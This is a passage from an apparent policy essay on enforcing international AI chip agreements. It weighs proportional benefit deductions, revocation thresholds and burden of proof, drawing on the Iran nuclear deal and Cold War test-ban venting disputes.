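A government that values 1,000 undeclared chips at 15% of its benefits will accept a 12% deduction to keep them, and may regard the deduction as permission. The provider does not know how much the recipient values the chips, so it cannot tell what rate would deter concealment, and a very high rate makes deductions more erratic for honest governments. The agreement can reduce the problem by stating that the recipient must declare or surrender any chips that inspectors identify, even after a deduction. The rate could also rise for each quarter in which the recipient refused.

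Some benefits are also hard to divide. A provider can meter computing time by the hour, but a recipient either has access to a particular AI model or does not. The provider can partly solve this by suspending access for short periods, since 6% of a quarter is about five days. Chips already delivered are even harder to take back, so the provider should spread deliveries over the life of the agreement.

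The most serious objection is that the last chips before a breakout may be worth far more than the first. In the earlier example, a recipient could break out with 4,000 chips and gain the equivalent of 18 quarters of benefits. If it adds 500 chips a quarter, it would reach 4,000 in eight quarters, and deductions of 12% per 1,000 chips would take away a little over two quarters of benefits in that time. A steeper rate cannot solve this, because the provider cannot withdraw more than it supplies. Even if the recipient lost all its benefits for those eight quarters, it would lose less than it gained by breaking out.

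A hard limit on the total reduces the incentive to build toward breakout. Suppose the provider revokes all benefits once its estimate of the stock exceeds 2,490 chips, the threshold from the section on running totals. A recipient adding 500 chips a quarter then has about a 1% chance of reaching 4,000 before revocation, which reduces the average value of the prize to roughly 20% of one quarter's benefits. This assumes that inspectors can remove the chips or otherwise stop the breakout after revocation. As with the tolerance band, a second measurement before revocation would reduce false alarms.

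### Iran's nuclear deal

Iran's nuclear agreement had a mechanism for revoking all sanctions relief but little provision for revoking only part of it. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to lift sanctions, and Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The exchange began on 16 January 2016, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked Iran's compliance.

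Iran soon went slightly over the limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors need to run, with a stock of 130.9 tonnes in February 2016. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) describes a second excess that autumn. Inspectors measured 130.0 tonnes on 25 October, the agency's head expressed concern on 2 November, and the stock was 130.1 tonnes on 8 November. Iran announced the next day that it would export five tonnes, then added six more, and the agency had sealed all 11 tonnes by 13 November (IAEA, 2016).

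Murphy (2016), in *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit*, described the cap as a soft limit. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fourth Iran Deal Report* was more critical, saying that Iran had kept producing for two weeks after reaching the cap when it could have poured the surplus into a river. Still, the excess was less than 0.1% of the limit, and Iran lost no benefits as it prepared to export about a hundred times that excess.

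The United States left the agreement on 8 May 2018. Exactly a year later, President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would no longer observe the cap on its uranium stock. He gave the remaining parties 60 days to deliver sanctions relief before Iran also exceeded the permitted enrichment level, according to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*.

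| Date | What exceeded the limit | Amount | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Enriched uranium | 205.0 kg | 202.8 kg |
| 8 July 2019 | Enrichment level | about 4.5% | 3.67% |
| 17 November 2019 | Heavy water | 131.5 tonnes | 130 tonnes |
| 31 May 2025 | Enriched uranium | 8,413 kg | 202.8 kg |
| 31 May 2025 | Enrichment level | up to 60% | 3.67% |

The July stock figure is from the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). A week later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) confirmed enrichment above 3.67%, and Iran supplied the 4.5% figure. Iran also reported the heavy-water excess in November, a day before the IAEA (2019) measured it.

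*Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025)), the notice that triggered the return of UN sanctions, gives the 2025 figures. The stock then included 408.6 kg enriched up to 60%, over nine times the quantity from which the IAEA considers a bomb possible. In a letter three weeks earlier, France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) had put the total at more than 40 times the limit (E3 (2025)). Both letters give the stock in kilograms of UF6, the gas that centrifuges enrich, for which the limit was 300 kg. But the ratio of 40 results only from dividing the stock by 202.8 kg, the limit for the uranium in the gas. Dividing by 300 kg gives a ratio of 28. A provider that deducts benefits in proportion to a total would have to settle in advance which units to use.

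The E3 activated the agreement's dispute procedure on 14 January 2020. The parties extended its deadlines, met repeatedly and negotiated through 2021 and 2022. According to the E3, Iran rejected two proposed settlements. The E3 kept the sanctions relief in place throughout.

On 28 August 2025 they finally used the snapback mechanism. It allowed any participant to notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", after which the old UN sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block continued sanctions relief but not the return of sanctions. Only four members voted to continue the relief on 19 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. SunStar's *Iran sanctions reactivated* (2025), citing a UN note, reports that six sanctions resolutions took effect again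 on 27 September.

Reversing the vote protected the response from deadlock, but someone still had to trigger it, and it could only restore all UN sanctions at once. Triggering it in July 2019 would have restored them over an excess of 1%. The E3 waited more than six years and acted seven weeks before the mechanism was due to expire.

Iran gives a different account in a letter reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In it, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi calls the steps "remedial measures". He argues that Iran invoked the dispute procedure on 10 May 2018, two days after the American withdrawal, and that the Europeans never delivered the normal trade they had promised. He also argues that they had no standing to trigger snapback, and says Russia and China agree. The E3 reply that they tried to support trade and that the agreement's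 coordinator recognised no Iranian complaint before July 2020.

The dates support Iran's claim that its open departures from the limits followed a loss of benefits. That loss explains the first small excesses better than the enrichment of uranium to 60%. The E3 see no credible civilian use for uranium enriched to that level, although Iran may have wanted it partly as bargaining leverage. The American withdrawal makes it hard to know whether proportional deductions would have worked. They would have given the Europeans a usable response in July 2019, but the United States had already withdrawn much of what Iran stood to lose. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, warned that punishing states that had limited their nuclear programmes would weaken sanctions as a tool.

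Iran announced most of these steps, and inspectors confirmed them. The case is therefore evidence about tolerated steps, with little bearing on whether a provider could detect hidden ones.

### Who decides, and on what proof

An agreement needs to specify who may start a withdrawal of benefits. The United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, and thirteen Security Council members rejected its notice, according to a statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*. A provider that has stopped supplying benefits should lose the right to make findings.

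*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) compares four disputes over violations. Only one, a bilateral dispute, ended in both compliance and peace, when the Soviet Union gave up an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk after years of American pressure. In the other three, enforcing states disagreed or lost interest. The paper includes only cases with violations, so it cannot show how often agreements fail, but its advice to plan responses to likely violations in advance is still sensible. In an inducement regime, a technical body's estimate could trigger the deduction automatically, subject to the public vote suggested earlier.

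The provider can make small deductions without deciding whether a recipient is cheating. It deducts according to its estimate of undeclared chips and corrects errors after later estimates, much as an electricity company bills from estimated meter readings. Revoking benefits does require deciding, and an estimate two standard errors above zero is weaker proof than it sounds. Suppose one recipient in ten holds 2,000 undeclared chips, the rest hold none, and the standard error is 1,000 chips. An estimate of exactly 2,000 is 7.4 times as likely for a cheating recipient as for an honest one, but honest recipients are nine times as common, so the chance that this recipient is cheating is about 45%. If a second, independent estimate gives the same figure, the chance rises to 86%.

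The proof required depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a wrongful revocation does four times as much harm as letting a breach pass, the provider should revoke only when it is at least 80% sure that a breach occurred. In this example, one estimate would justify an inspection, and two would justify revocation.

A recipient controls most of the evidence about its own chips, which is a reason to shift the burden of proof onto it at some point. Acton (2009), in *Deterring Safeguards Violations*, proposed that states presume the most serious deliberate breaches of nuclear inspection rules also broke the ban on making nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could similarly presume a breach when a recipient blocks a count or destroys records, but not merely because an estimate is high.

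Iran's situation since 2025 shows the difficulty. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June of that year, and inspectors have not returned to them. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November 2026 the IAEA was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) points out that this means evidence is missing, not that the IAEA found any diversion. A week later, the United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026). Whether or not that accusation is fair, a recipient should not have to prove what was in a building that a provider has destroyed.

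For ordinary ambiguous findings, the recipient could have a duty to explain or repay. Suppose the provider estimates that the recipient has 1,500 undeclared chips. The recipient has 30 days to respond, and shows inspectors 1,200 chips that it had failed to register on time. Those chips are added to the declared stock and count towards its limit, and the deduction covers only the remaining 300. If the recipient explains nothing, the deduction covers all 1,500 and it must admit inspectors. If inspectors identify a deliberate surplus, the repayment should exceed the gain. If they find only half of such surpluses, the repayment must be at least twice the gain to remove the expected profit.

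### Quiet handling or publicity

A provider that suspects a breach can raise it privately or announce it. Carnegie and Carson model this choice for nuclear weapons in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. In their model, an enforcer knows that a state has broken the rules, but the state's neighbour does not. Announcing the breach may push the violator back into compliance, but it may also lead the neighbour to arm.

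Suppose, with invented values, that keeping the rules is worth 5 to the neighbour. Arming is worth 3, plus 4 if the first state is also armed, because the neighbour then restores the balance. The neighbour complies if it thinks the first state is complying, since 5 exceeds 3, and arms if it learns otherwise, since 7 exceeds 5. The enforcer does best to publicise the violation if exposure would make the first state back down, and to hide the evidence if the first state would carry on regardless. Hiding the evidence has no purpose if the neighbour would make the same choice whatever it learned. It also fails if the neighbour knows enough about everyone's interests to work out what has happened.

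A provider with ten recipients faces a similar choice. If it announces that one of them holds 1,500 undeclared chips and will keep them, the other nine may want the same. Staying silent prevents this only until someone leaks the finding, and the recipient holding the chips may take the silence as acceptance.

That happened with underground nuclear tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed them only if no radioactive debris crossed the border, but some tests vented gas and particles into other countries. The National Security Archive (2013) has published the diplomatic record. Washington first complained about a Soviet test of 15 January 1965, and Moscow denied that any debris had left the country. The Americans thought the treaty covered gases as well as particles, while the Soviets thought it covered only particles. In 1967 Moscow asked Washington to stop raising the incidents.

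By 1971 American officials were referring to a "gentlemen's agreement" not to publicise venting, though it may never have been more than a habit. They still protested privately about the worst cases, to keep a record for Congress, encourage better containment and prepare for Soviet accusations. A Soviet diplomat understood the arrangement as a promise not to keep mentioning "small events". Soviet tests kept venting, and the private protests continued into the mid-1980s.

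The United States had its own serious accident in December 1970, when a test called Baneberry sent particles into Canada. The accident made front pages, and the government suspended testing for six months and improved its containment. Publicity seems to have achieved more in Washington than years of private protest did in Moscow, but the American government, unlike the Soviet one, answered to voters. Washington's motive for secrecy also differed from the one in Carnegie and Carson's model, because it mainly wanted to protect nuclear testing from public criticism.

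Quiet handling helped to preserve the treaty, but the protests carried no penalty. A provider can keep its first questions private and still make the deduction, then publish all deductions after a fixed delay. The recipient can infer the estimate from the deduction, so if it loses 6%, it knows the estimate was 500 chips. Under a proportional rule this helps a cheat very little, because the next chip adds the same deduction whatever the estimate. It matters more near the hard limit, where a cheat could use the deductions to judge how much further it can go. Making deductions once a year, with interest, would give it less information.

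### Agreements made close to breakout

How harsh the penalty must be depends on when the parties make the deal. In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe develop a theory of agreements that stop a state from pursuing nuclear weapons, and find that such deals are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the state seems close to success. The threat of sanctions can enforce an early deal, but a late one needs the threat of immediate conflict, because the state could finish a weapon before sanctions had much effect. A late deal must also offer the state more, since it is giving up more. They report that the historical record supports these predictions.

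Their theory also implies that a state expecting a generous late offer will refuse a modest early one and continue its programme. In an inducement regime, a recipient could move gradually towards breakout to renegotiate. A provider that responds to 3,000 undeclared chips with a better offer would reward the steps its deductions were meant to discourage, and other recipients would notice. The provider should therefore require the recipient to surrender the chips before discussing new benefits.

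Deductions are unlikely to be a sufficient penalty for a recipient that already has nearly enough hardware when the agreement begins. The 2025 draft treaty allows for military strikes in such cases, but threatening force requires better evidence than making a deduction, because a mistaken strike can't be reversed. Drafters who want to rely on benefits alone would do better to reach the agreement early, or to make the removal of surplus hardware a condition of the first delivery.
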